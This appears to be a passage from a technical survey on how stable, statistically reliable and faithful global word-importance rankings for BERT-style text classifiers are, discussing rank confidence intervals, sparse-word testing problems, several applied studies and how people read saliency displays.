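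Stability differed most between tasks. Explanations were more stable for distinguishing astrophysics abstracts from number theory abstracts than for distinguishing news from opinion. Loncour and colleagues suggest that the scientific fields have more distinctive vocabularies, though the two tasks' texts also differ in length and language. An analyst can expect a more stable ranking when a few words determine the class than when many words each contribute a little.

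### When models rank two words in opposite orders

Retraining matters most for redundant words such as "Posting" and "Host", since each new model may rely more on one or the other.

Caraker and colleagues use such cases to show that a ranking cannot always be faithful, stable and complete. They call a ranking faithful to a model if it puts $j$ above $k$ whenever the model gives $j$ the higher importance, stable if it is the same for all models, and complete if it orders every pair. Suppose one model gives "Posting" the higher importance and another gives it to "Host". A complete ranking must put one of the two words first, and a stable ranking must put the same word first for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one of the models.

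In a test on newsgroup posts with 1,000 word features and 50 tree-based models, the word with the highest score changed between models in 60% of the documents. The full rankings had an average correlation of 0.905. Caraker and colleagues report that only two word pairs changed order more than 10% of the time, and that "eternal" and "hell" were the less stable pair. That count presumably covers only correlated words, because a rank correlation of 0.905 usually means that about 13% of all pairs are in opposite orders. Two unrelated words can also swap places if their importance is nearly equal.

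They also trained DistilBERT with five seeds on 2,000 sentiment examples and ranked the words in ten sentences by the attention each received. The order was unstable in 14.5% of adjacent token pairs, including "not" and "bad". With five models, a pair passes the 10% threshold if just one model orders it differently. The average rank correlation between models was 0.956, so most of each ranking stayed the same. Attention weights are not attribution scores, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

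Their remedy is to average the importance scores of several models and report a tie where the order remains unclear. If two words differ in average importance by $\Delta$, and this difference has a standard deviation of $\sigma_\Delta$ between models, an average over $M$ models gives the wrong order with a probability of about

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{M}}{\sigma_\Delta}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a difference half as large as its standard deviation, one model is wrong 31% of the time, and 11 models bring this below 5%. A difference a tenth as large needs 271 models.

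Averaging across models can be slow to stabilize a ranking. In their medical data, two nearly equal features changed order in 45% of comparisons between single models and also in 45% of comparisons between averages of ten models. The rate was zero for averages of 50, but only 50 models were available, so those averages were all the same.

An average over models is also unsuitable for auditing a particular model. If one model in twenty relies on a surname, that reliance will barely show in the average, even though that model may be the one in use.

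### Confidence intervals for ranks

In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2024) measure how much the feature ranking for a single trained model depends on the sample. In their main example, a model predicts bicycle rentals from features such as the hour and the month. They drew 1,000 samples of 50 observations and ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP score in each. One order appeared in 69.4% of the samples, and another, with the month and the working-day indicator swapped, appeared in 29.1%. A report based on one sample would not show this variation.

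Their method gives each feature a range of ranks. It treats the feature's absolute score in each observation as one measurement, and defines the true rank as the one that an infinite sample would give. For each pair of features, it takes the difference between their scores in every observation and runs a paired $t$-test in each direction:

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference and $s_d$ its standard deviation. Pairing matters because scores from the same observation tend to rise and fall together.

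Running many tests produces some false positives, so the method then adjusts the p-values. With Holm's procedure and $K$ tests, it multiplies the smallest p-value by $K$, the next by $K-1$ and so on, and keeps each adjusted value at least as large as the one before it. Finally, it uses the significant differences to find each feature's best and worst possible ranks, with rank 1 as the most important. The best is 1 plus the number of features that score significantly higher, and the worst is the total number of features minus the number that score significantly lower.

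In this example, three words each have a score in the same 100 reviews. The mean absolute score is 0.20 for "awful", 0.14 for "dull" and 0.12 for "film". Of the six one-sided tests, the three that follow the observed order give these results.

| Test | Mean difference | Standard deviation | $t$ | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "awful" above "film" | 0.08 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 0.00006 | 0.0004 |
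| "awful" above "dull" | 0.06 | 0.20 | 3.00 | 0.0017 | 0.009 |
| "dull" above "film" | 0.02 | 0.15 | 1.33 | 0.093 | 0.37 |

At an error level of 10%, the first two differences are significant. "Awful" has no word above it and two below, so its rank is 1. "Dull" and "film" each have one word above and none below, so each has a range of 2 to 3. Without the adjustment, the third test would also have passed, and each word would have had a single rank. With the same averages and standard deviations, separating "dull" from "film" would take about 220 reviews.

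The probability that every range contains its word's true rank is at least 90%. A range can miss the true rank only if at least one significant result is false, and Holm's procedure keeps the chance of any such error below 10%. Because the guarantee covers all the ranges together, it still holds if a reader picks out the top words after seeing the list.

The result can also be read as two tiers, with "awful" in the first and the other two words in the second. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) recommends such tiers for tree-based models when the data can't support an exact order. Short lists from language models may need similar caution. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) fitted weights to 75 features of a language model (not words) on different samples of 2,000 prompts. The weights had the same sign 77–80% of the time, but the top-five lists from two samples could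 share as few as two features.

### Thousands of words, mostly absent

The number of tests grows with the square of the vocabulary size. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* objects that correcting for every pair drastically reduces the power to detect real differences. For 10,000 words, there are almost 100 million one-sided tests, and the smallest p-value must be below one in a billion. That requires a $t$ of about 6, compared with a little over 2 for three words. Detecting the same difference would take roughly eight times as many texts, which is demanding but often possible.

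The absence of most words from most texts is a bigger obstacle. A paired test needs a score for both words in every text, so an absent word has to count as zero. Suppose a word occurs in $m$ of $n$ texts, with $m$ much smaller than $n$, and always has the same score $a$. Comparing it with a word that always scores zero gives

$$t \approx \frac{a\,m/n}{a\sqrt{m/n}\,/\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{m}$$

Because the score cancels out, $t$ can't be much above $\sqrt{m}$, however strongly the model responds to the word. It is lower when the scores vary. In a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a word that occurs in fewer than about 36 texts can't be separated even from one that has no effect.

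Counting absences as zero also makes a word's mean depend on how common the word is. An analyst who wants the average effect per occurrence has to leave out the texts without the word. But two words that each occur in 1% of texts may almost never occur together, so a paired test would have almost no texts to use. A test for two separate groups would be more suitable, and Neuhof and Benjamini's counting step works with any test that has a reliable error rate.

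Rank ranges may be unreliable here because a word's scores are mostly zeros with a few large values. Neuhof and Benjamini ran a simulation with 30 features and very long-tailed scores, where the target was for all the ranges to be correct in 90% of samples. Ranges built with Holm's procedure met that standard in only 8% of samples of 100 and 1% of samples of 3,000. A version that resamples the data did better, with 63% and 14%. A sample that misses the rare large scores underestimates both the average score and its uncertainty.

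They recommend a more robust test for such data, but the usual robust averages work poorly for words. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest 10% of scores would be zero for any word that occurs in fewer than 10% of texts.

Unimportant words also make the ranges wide. In a dataset with 118 features, 31 had an importance of zero, and each of them got a range covering all 31 lowest ranks. A classifier's vocabulary may contain thousands of such words. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest filtering them out first.

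The filter must use different scores from the tests, or it will favour words that scored high by luck. An analyst could choose 50 candidate words on half of the texts and calculate the ranges on the other half. That leaves 2,450 tests and requires a $t$ of about 3.9, so a word needs at least 16 texts in the second half instead of 36. The ranges then give each word's place among the 50 candidates, not in the whole vocabulary.

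Another option is to test only the top of the list. The procedure in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* first tests whether the leading feature really ranks above all the others, taking into account that it was chosen for having the highest score. If it does, the procedure repeats the test for second place and continues down the list until a test fails. This gives the number of top ranks that the data support, without correcting for comparisons between all pairs. The procedure assumes that the scores are independent and normally distributed, which Chen, Tang and Allen (2025) argue in *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking* is rarely true in practice.

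Chen and colleagues propose training many small models on random subsets of the rows and features, averaging the ranks, discarding the lower half of the features and repeating the process. This avoids spending computation on features that are unlikely to rank highly. Their guarantee requires a number of models on the order of $M^3/m$, where $M$ is now the number of features and $m$ the number in each subset. For 10,000 words in subsets of 100, that is at least ten billion trainings, which is infeasible for BERT. Halving the list is still useful, because an analyst can limit explanations of further texts to the remaining words.

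### Ranges for retrained models

The same counting method can describe variation between models. In a second experiment, on reoffending data, Neuhof and Benjamini trained each model on a new sample of 3,000 people and treated its whole list of importance scores as one measurement. They used the same 600 people to explain every model. With ten models, many ranges overlapped; with 40, the ranges were narrower.

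If every model explains the same texts, each word has a score from each model, which removes the problem of absent words. But a word that occurs in three of those texts is judged on the same three every time, so its range measures how much the models vary, not how well those texts represent the word's use.

The method also assumes that the models are independent, but the runs in SACX are not. Each run trains on 67% of the same set of pages, so any two runs share about two-thirds of their training data. Dividing the variance between runs by 100 would make the average look far more precise than it is.

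*xplainfi* (2026), a software package for measuring feature importance, offers the Nadeau–Bengio correction for this problem. It replaces the factor $1/N$ for $N$ runs with

$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}$$

For 100 runs with a 33/67 split, the factor rises from 0.01 to about 0.50, which makes the standard error seven times as large. Nadeau and Bengio derived the correction for prediction errors, so it is only a rough guide for attribution scores. But the second term doesn't shrink with more runs, so a linguist who wants to know whether "monday" marks opinion pages in general would learn more from a second collection of pages than from training another 100 times on the first.

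## How global word rankings are used and read

Analysts who publish a word ranking mostly judge it by whether the words make sense. Four studies from 2023 to 2026 applied such rankings to BERT and similar classifiers, in news, medicine, classrooms and online comments. Only one tested whether the words on its global list change the model's predictions. Accurate scores can also mislead, because an average hides how a word's effect varies and because readers respond to features of the display unrelated to the scores.

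### Two detectors of biased news

Ghosh compared two news-bias classifiers, bias-detector and a version of RoBERTa with extra pretraining for this subject. Both classified test sentences from BABE, a dataset in which experts labelled each sentence as biased or unbiased. For each model, Ghosh computed SHAP scores for 100 biased sentences that it flagged, 100 unbiased sentences that it didn't flag, and all of its false positives, the unbiased sentences that it flagged. Bias-detector had 37 false positives and the RoBERTa model had 12. The samples leave out the biased sentences that the models missed, so the rankings can't show what led to those errors.

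Ghosh summed the scores of each word's pieces, then ranked words by mean absolute score. The top ten for bias-detector include "boasted", "bloated", "dubious" and "antisemitic". For the RoBERTa model, they include "heartlessness", "flippantly" and "lashed". These are plausible signs of slanted writing, but the mean absolute score doesn't take frequency into account. In samples of just over 200 sentences, words like "flippantly" may have occurred only once. Ghosh did not test whether deleting or replacing any of the words changed the predictions.

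The main finding is that bias-detector's mean absolute score was higher in false positives than in correctly flagged sentences, while the RoBERTa model showed the opposite pattern. Ghosh concludes that bias-detector has stronger internal evidence when it is wrong. But sentence length also affects this average, because SHAP scores add up to a fixed total. If a sentence's scores are all positive and add up to 0.4, they average 0.04 in a 10-word sentence and 0.02 in a 20-word one.

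Words that count against a prediction also raise the average. The highest-ranked words in bias-detector's false positives include "said", "tuesday" and "could", which all have negative scores. These words lowered the predicted probability of bias, but they still add to the supposed evidence for it. Comparing the sums of the positive scores would be a better test.

The paper also reports a false positive rate of 5.7% for the RoBERTa model and 15.6% for bias-detector, and says RoBERTa has 63% fewer false positives. These rates are 12 out of 212 and 37 out of 237, which are shares of the SHAP samples, not of the test set. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply a test set of 1,000 sentences, 441 of them unbiased. The false positive rates are therefore 2.7% and 8.4%, a reduction of 68%.

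The RoBERTa model also missed more biased sentences than bias-detector, 165 against 111, and made more errors overall. The paper's significance test compares all errors, so its result in favour of bias-detector doesn't show that the difference in false positives is significant.

### Dementia in transcribed speech

In medicine, readers could mistake a plausible word list for a clinical finding. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, explained BERT models that predict dementia from speech transcripts. In the test data, people describe the "Cookie Theft" picture, in which a boy on a stool reaches for a cookie jar.

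Their main model adds a sentence about the patient's diagnosis to each transcript, with a blank for BERT to fill. Words such as "dementia" and "disordered" in the blank count toward dementia, and "healthy" counts against it. The researchers compared this model with two ordinary BERT classifiers, one of which read the same added text. They trained each model on 213 transcripts, using five random seeds, and tested it on 48. The fill-in model was right 82.9% of the time, and the ordinary classifiers were right 80.8% of the time.

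The researchers scored tokens with Integrated Gradients and averaged each token's scores over all its occurrences, once using signed scores and once using absolute values. They didn't merge subword pieces into whole words. They dropped continuation pieces of one or two characters but kept longer ones, so "ing" ranks second on one of their lists.

To avoid reading too much into rare tokens, the study required each token to have at least ten occurrences and an average of five transcripts. This threshold is looser than it sounds because the counts include the same transcripts once for each of the five seeds. For example, the table counts 25 occurrences of "quiet", which occurs only five times in the data.

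For the fill-in model, "reach", "out" and "something" had the highest signed averages, and "okay" had the lowest. Most of the top tokens were conversational fillers or words for things in the picture. "Uh" counted slightly against dementia, although other research links fillers with cognitive impairment. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde do not treat these results as clinical evidence.

They also computed SHAP scores for one of the five fill-in models. Of the 20 tokens in their lists of highest and lowest signed averages, 11 had the same sign under SHAP as under Integrated Gradients, about as many as expected by chance. "Cookies" counted toward dementia with Integrated Gradients and against it with SHAP. Some of the disagreement may arise because the Integrated Gradients scores were averaged over five models, while the SHAP scores came from one.

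The researchers then masked the tokens with the highest positive scores and measured how far the probability of dementia fell. In another test, they restored such tokens and measured how far the probability rose. Positive numbers in the table are consistent with the explanation.

| Model | Fall after masking the top 20% | Rise after restoring the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Fill-in model | 0.006 | −0.035 |
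| Ordinary classifier | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| Ordinary classifier with added text | 0.043 | 0.079 |

The most accurate model has the least faithful explanations. Restoring the tokens that supposedly indicate dementia made the model slightly less likely to predict dementia. The added text alone can't explain this, because the ordinary classifier that also received the added text behaved normally. If the tests used BERT's mask token, that could be part of the cause. The fill-in model also uses this token for its blank, so a masked transcript would contain many extra blanks.

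The numbers warrant some caution because the masking effects are small compared with the variation between seeds, and the study has no comparison with random tokens. As the paper defines them, the two tests should also give identical results, because restoring the masked tokens reverses the masking. The results differ, so the restoring test presumably began with other tokens masked too.

More importantly for a global ranking, the tests ranked words separately for each transcript, so they provide evidence about the local scores, not the averages in the published lists. Testing those lists would mean masking a word such as "reach" or "okay" in every transcript where it occurs.

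### What signed and absolute averages conceal

Reporting both averages, as Ghosh and the dementia researchers do, is better than reporting one. The table compares two simpler words with a hypothetical word that scores +0.4 in half of its uses and −0.4 in the rest.

| Scores across uses | Signed average | Absolute average |
|---|---|---|
| +0.4 in half, −0.4 in half | 0 | 0.4 |
| always +0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
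| always 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first word looks the same as one the model ignores when ranked by signed average, and the same as one that always favours the same class when ranked by absolute average. The signed average also depends on the mix of texts. If 80% of the word's uses were of the positive kind, the average would be 0.24, although the model would treat each kind of use as before.

With both averages, a reader can work out how much a word pushes in each direction. If $\bar a$ is the signed average and $\overline{|a|}$ the absolute one, the average positive and negative contributions per use are

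$$\frac{\overline{|a|}+\bar a}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\overline{|a|}-\bar a}{2}$$

In the dementia study, "cookies" has a signed average of 0.113 and an absolute average of 0.298, so its positive scores contribute 0.206 per use and its negative scores 0.093. For "okay", positive scores contribute 0.030 and negative scores 0.548, so nearly all of its effect is against a dementia prediction.

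The two averages don't show how often a word's score changes sign, or why. A word that scores +0.8 in a quarter of its uses, −0.8 in another quarter and zero in the rest has the same averages as the first word in the table. The sign may depend on the surrounding text, as with "not", but it may also differ between retrained models. The signed average for "cookies" has a standard deviation of 0.19 between seeds, which is larger than the average. To find the cause, an analyst could plot the scores separately for each model and read some of the texts where the word scores highest and lowest.

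Another common choice is to rank words by the absolute value of their average signed score. *Explainable Collaborative Problem Solving Diagnosis with BERT using SHAP* (Wong, Bulathwela and Cukurova, 2025) does this for BERT models that classify what students say while solving a problem together. If a word scores +0.4 and −0.4 equally often, its average is zero and it drops to the bottom of the list.

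One model sorts remarks into neutral, negative and positive emotional states. The words ranked highest for "negative" include "huh", "wah" and "uh", which fits the class. The list for "neutral" is nearly the same with the signs reversed. "Huh", for instance, scores 0.78 for negative and −0.77 for neutral. The second list adds very little information because the three probabilities must add up to one and positive remarks are rare, so a word that raises the probability of negative or neutral has to lower that of the other.

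Wong and colleagues also ranked pieces of words without joining them back together. "Walao", a Singaporean expression of surprise, appears on the neutral list as "wal" in 14th place and "ao" in 20th, with scores of −0.25 and −0.18. If these pieces occur only in "walao", the whole word's score is their sum, −0.43, which would put it in eighth place.

The researchers judged the lists by whether the words suited the classes. Words from the maths problem, such as "radius" and "diagram", counted towards the class for building a shared understanding, while "02" counted towards a class about regulating the group's work, for no clear reason. They conclude that good accuracy doesn't guarantee reasonable explanations. An odd word may result from a fault in the model, a fault in the explanation, or a rare token with one high score, and only a test on the model could show which.

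### Clustering whole explanations

An average also hides which high-scoring words occur together. In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) therefore grouped texts with similar local explanations before looking for patterns. They used BERT and scored each token by the length of its gradient vector, so their scores have no sign.

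Each text was represented by a vector with one entry per vocabulary item. If an item occurred several times in the text, its entry was its highest score there. All but the five highest entries were then set to zero, and the vectors were scaled to a standard length and clustered with a standard algorithm.

They first tried this on film reviews with an artificial rule, in which a pair of inserted tokens determined the label. One cluster contained all 227 texts that followed the rule and no others. But clustering BERT's internal vectors for whole texts worked just as well, so this test didn't show that the explanations were needed.

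The result was clearer with real reviews. The researchers took 2,500 reviews from the film site IMDB that BERT had classified as negative and divided them into five clusters. Four had top words like "terrible" and "boring". In the fifth, the top tokens were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2", because many reviewers end with a rating such as "3 out of 10". BERT could classify these reviews correctly from the rating, without using the rest of the text. Ratings appeared in 98% of the reviews in this cluster, which held half of all the reviews with ratings. When the reviews were clustered without attribution scores, no cluster had ratings in more than 16% of its reviews.

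The choice of explanation method mattered, since clusters based on Integrated Gradients did poorly on this task. The method also ignores word order, so it can't find a pattern that depends on "not" coming before "bad".

A plot of the same vectors for Wikipedia editors' comments, labelled as toxic or not, showed a tight group of non-toxic comments that all began with "redirect talk:". These comments were generated by software and made up more than 1% of the test set. They inflate a model's accuracy, though it can learn little about toxic language from them.

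Ebert and colleagues also made a global list for the toxicity classifier and tested it directly. They averaged the vectors of all toxic training comments and took the ten terms with the highest averages, excluding rare terms. A comment that lacks a term counts as zero for that term, so the average favours terms that are both common and influential.

They inserted each term at a random place in 10,000 non-toxic comments and measured how much the predicted probability of toxicity rose. They also masked the terms in toxic comments and measured how much that probability fell. For comparison, they used the ten words most strongly associated with the toxic label in the training data and an existing list of 13 terms for social groups.

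| List | Rise after inserting a term | Fall after masking a term |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average attribution | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Strongest association with the label | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Terms for social groups | 0.06 | 0.12 |

This is the best evidence in the four applied studies that a global list reflects the model. The two tests alter texts in opposite ways but rank the lists in the same order. The attribution scores also did better than word counts alone, although the measure of association tends to favour rarer words, and a baseline that accounted for frequency might have come closer.

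Finding training comments with similar explanations can also show why a classifier made a particular odd error. The classifier labelled the harmless comment "::: fine with me . ck" as toxic, with "ck" as its highest-scoring token. The training comments with the most similar explanations were toxic ones in which "ck" was left over from disguised swear words. The fragment itself was the cue, so a ranking that merged "ck" into longer words wherever possible could have hidden it.

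Ebert and colleagues found a likely reason for 22 of 28 puzzling errors this way. They found one for 20 using vectors based on word counts, so they don't claim a clear advantage.

### What developers do with rankings

Developers use these lists most. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten developers who had experience with explanation tools, nine of them with SHAP. All ten had ranked features by mean absolute score at some point, although the interviewers hadn't planned to ask about this. They used the rankings to get a general impression of a model, check that it relied on sensible features, choose features to examine more closely, and describe the model to colleagues. Several knew that the rankings had drawbacks, such as placing rare features with large effects low on the list.

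Seven of the ten then took part in a second study. Each saw the usual ranking for a model that predicted either income or the risk of death, and explained what the model had learned and how they would debug it. They answered again after seeing three more rankings. The first used the range, the difference between a feature's highest and lowest scores. The second used the typical range, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The third used the share of cases in which the feature was among the three with the largest absolute scores.

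The rankings differed depending on the measure. In the income model, capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute score but second by range, because a few people had extreme losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute score but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower mean absolute score but ranked in the top three for 34% of people.

Five participants looked for such disagreements to find insights or faults. One of them noticed patients with impossibly low blood pressure, probably because values were missing or mistyped. Three looked for features that ranked high on every list and became more confident in them.

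Overall, though, the participants became less certain that they understood the model. One was no longer sure which ranking to trust. Okeson and colleagues had hoped confidence would fall, because the single ranking had encouraged simple stories about a few features. But the study didn't measure whether the new answers were more accurate, and lower confidence is an improvement only if the earlier confidence was too high. Everyone also saw the single ranking first, so some of the change may have come from spending longer with the same model. The participants worried most about the time it would take to compare several rankings in their own work.

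The data were tables with at most a few dozen features, and every person had a value for each one. Text would need different statistics. If absent words count as zero, the typical range is zero for any word that occurs in fewer than 5% of texts, as most words in the vocabulary do. A word's share of top-three places also can't exceed the share of texts that contain it.

Calculating the ranges over occurrences instead would solve part of the problem. The word that scores ±0.4 would have a range of 0.8, while the word that always scores +0.4 would have a range of zero. But common words would tend to have wider ranges just because they have more chances of an extreme score.

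### How people read highlighted words

Tools often display local explanations by colouring the words of a text, with stronger colours for higher scores. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people read these colours correctly. Fifty online workers each saw 150 coloured review sentences and rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. The scores were random, so a word's score was unrelated to its meaning or length.

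Colour strength had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. But for the same colour, ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, perhaps because longer words have a larger coloured area. Words with strong positive or negative sentiment got higher ratings than neutral ones, which suggests that people mixed in their own views of what should matter. Ratings were lower in longer sentences and rose as the experiment went on.

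A German study with a fact-checking task confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and time. A third study, which used real Integrated Gradients scores, also found an effect of word length. Schuff and colleagues tested only whole words, but if a display coloured the pieces of a rare word separately, each piece would be short, and readers might underrate the word even if its total score was high.

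Replacing the colours with bars of equal width removed the effect of word length but not most of the other effects. Many global rankings already use bars, so they probably avoid the word-length effect. Readers may still see "awful" as more important than "the" when their bars are equal, but this hasn't been tested on sorted lists.

*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found that people's ratings of a word's importance depend on the colours of the words next to it, and that left and right neighbours have different effects.

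People may not prefer the display they read most accurately. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), readers of medical articles rated words highlighted by attention weights as moderately helpful at best. For systematic reviews, they gave coloured backgrounds an average of 2.6 out of 5 and bars 1.8. They also rated bars highest for frustration and effort.

In some languages, the labels can be unreadable. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, studied SHAP and LIME charts for Arabic, Persian, Hebrew and Urdu, which are written from right to left. The scores were correct, but the plotting software reversed the letters and broke the joins between them. Text recognition software got at least 82% of the characters wrong in every language, though Zia and Malik didn't test human readers. A June 2026 update to the plotting software fixed most of this but broke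 a popular workaround. They also point out that a fragment of an Arabic-script word has no valid form by itself, so a chart for BERT would need whole words.

### Usefulness and faithfulness

Studies of readers can show whether an explanation is clear, quick to use or helpful for a task, but usually not whether it is faithful. Workers in the study by Schuff and colleagues gave sensible ratings to random colours that didn't describe any model. Even a perfectly faithful score can mislead someone if a word's length or a strong opinion affects how they read it.

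Readers may not realize that an explanation describes the model. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which tested explanations of a fake-review detector, one participant thought the highlighting showed "whether the review is good". The vast majority of participants judged the highlighting negatively, and one asked for a short note on why each highlighted word was relevant. These complaints are a good reason to change the display, but they would apply whether or not the scores were accurate.

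Asking people to predict the model's behaviour comes closer to testing what they have learned about it. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), 30 online workers studied 40 film reviews with explanations of a classifier's predictions, then guessed its output for 20 new reviews. The explanations did not clearly help, but with only ten people for each type of explanation, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

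Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, also had people edit texts, in this case hotel reviews, to make a model less confident in classifying them as genuine or fake. With a linear bag-of-words model, people who had seen its coefficients during their training lowered its confidence more than people who had seen no explanations. With BERT, popular local explanations gave no such advantage, but a global list of word weights from a linear model trained to imitate BERT did.

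This result is evidence of faithfulness as well as usefulness. The researchers measured success by BERT's own output, so people could hardly have gained an advantage from the list unless some of its words affected BERT. The local explanations may have failed because they were unfaithful, or because they were right about the reviews they explained but of little use for new ones. A global ranking is supposed to solve the second problem, but the successful list came from a separate linear model, so the experiment doesn't show that a ranking averaged from local scores would help people as much.
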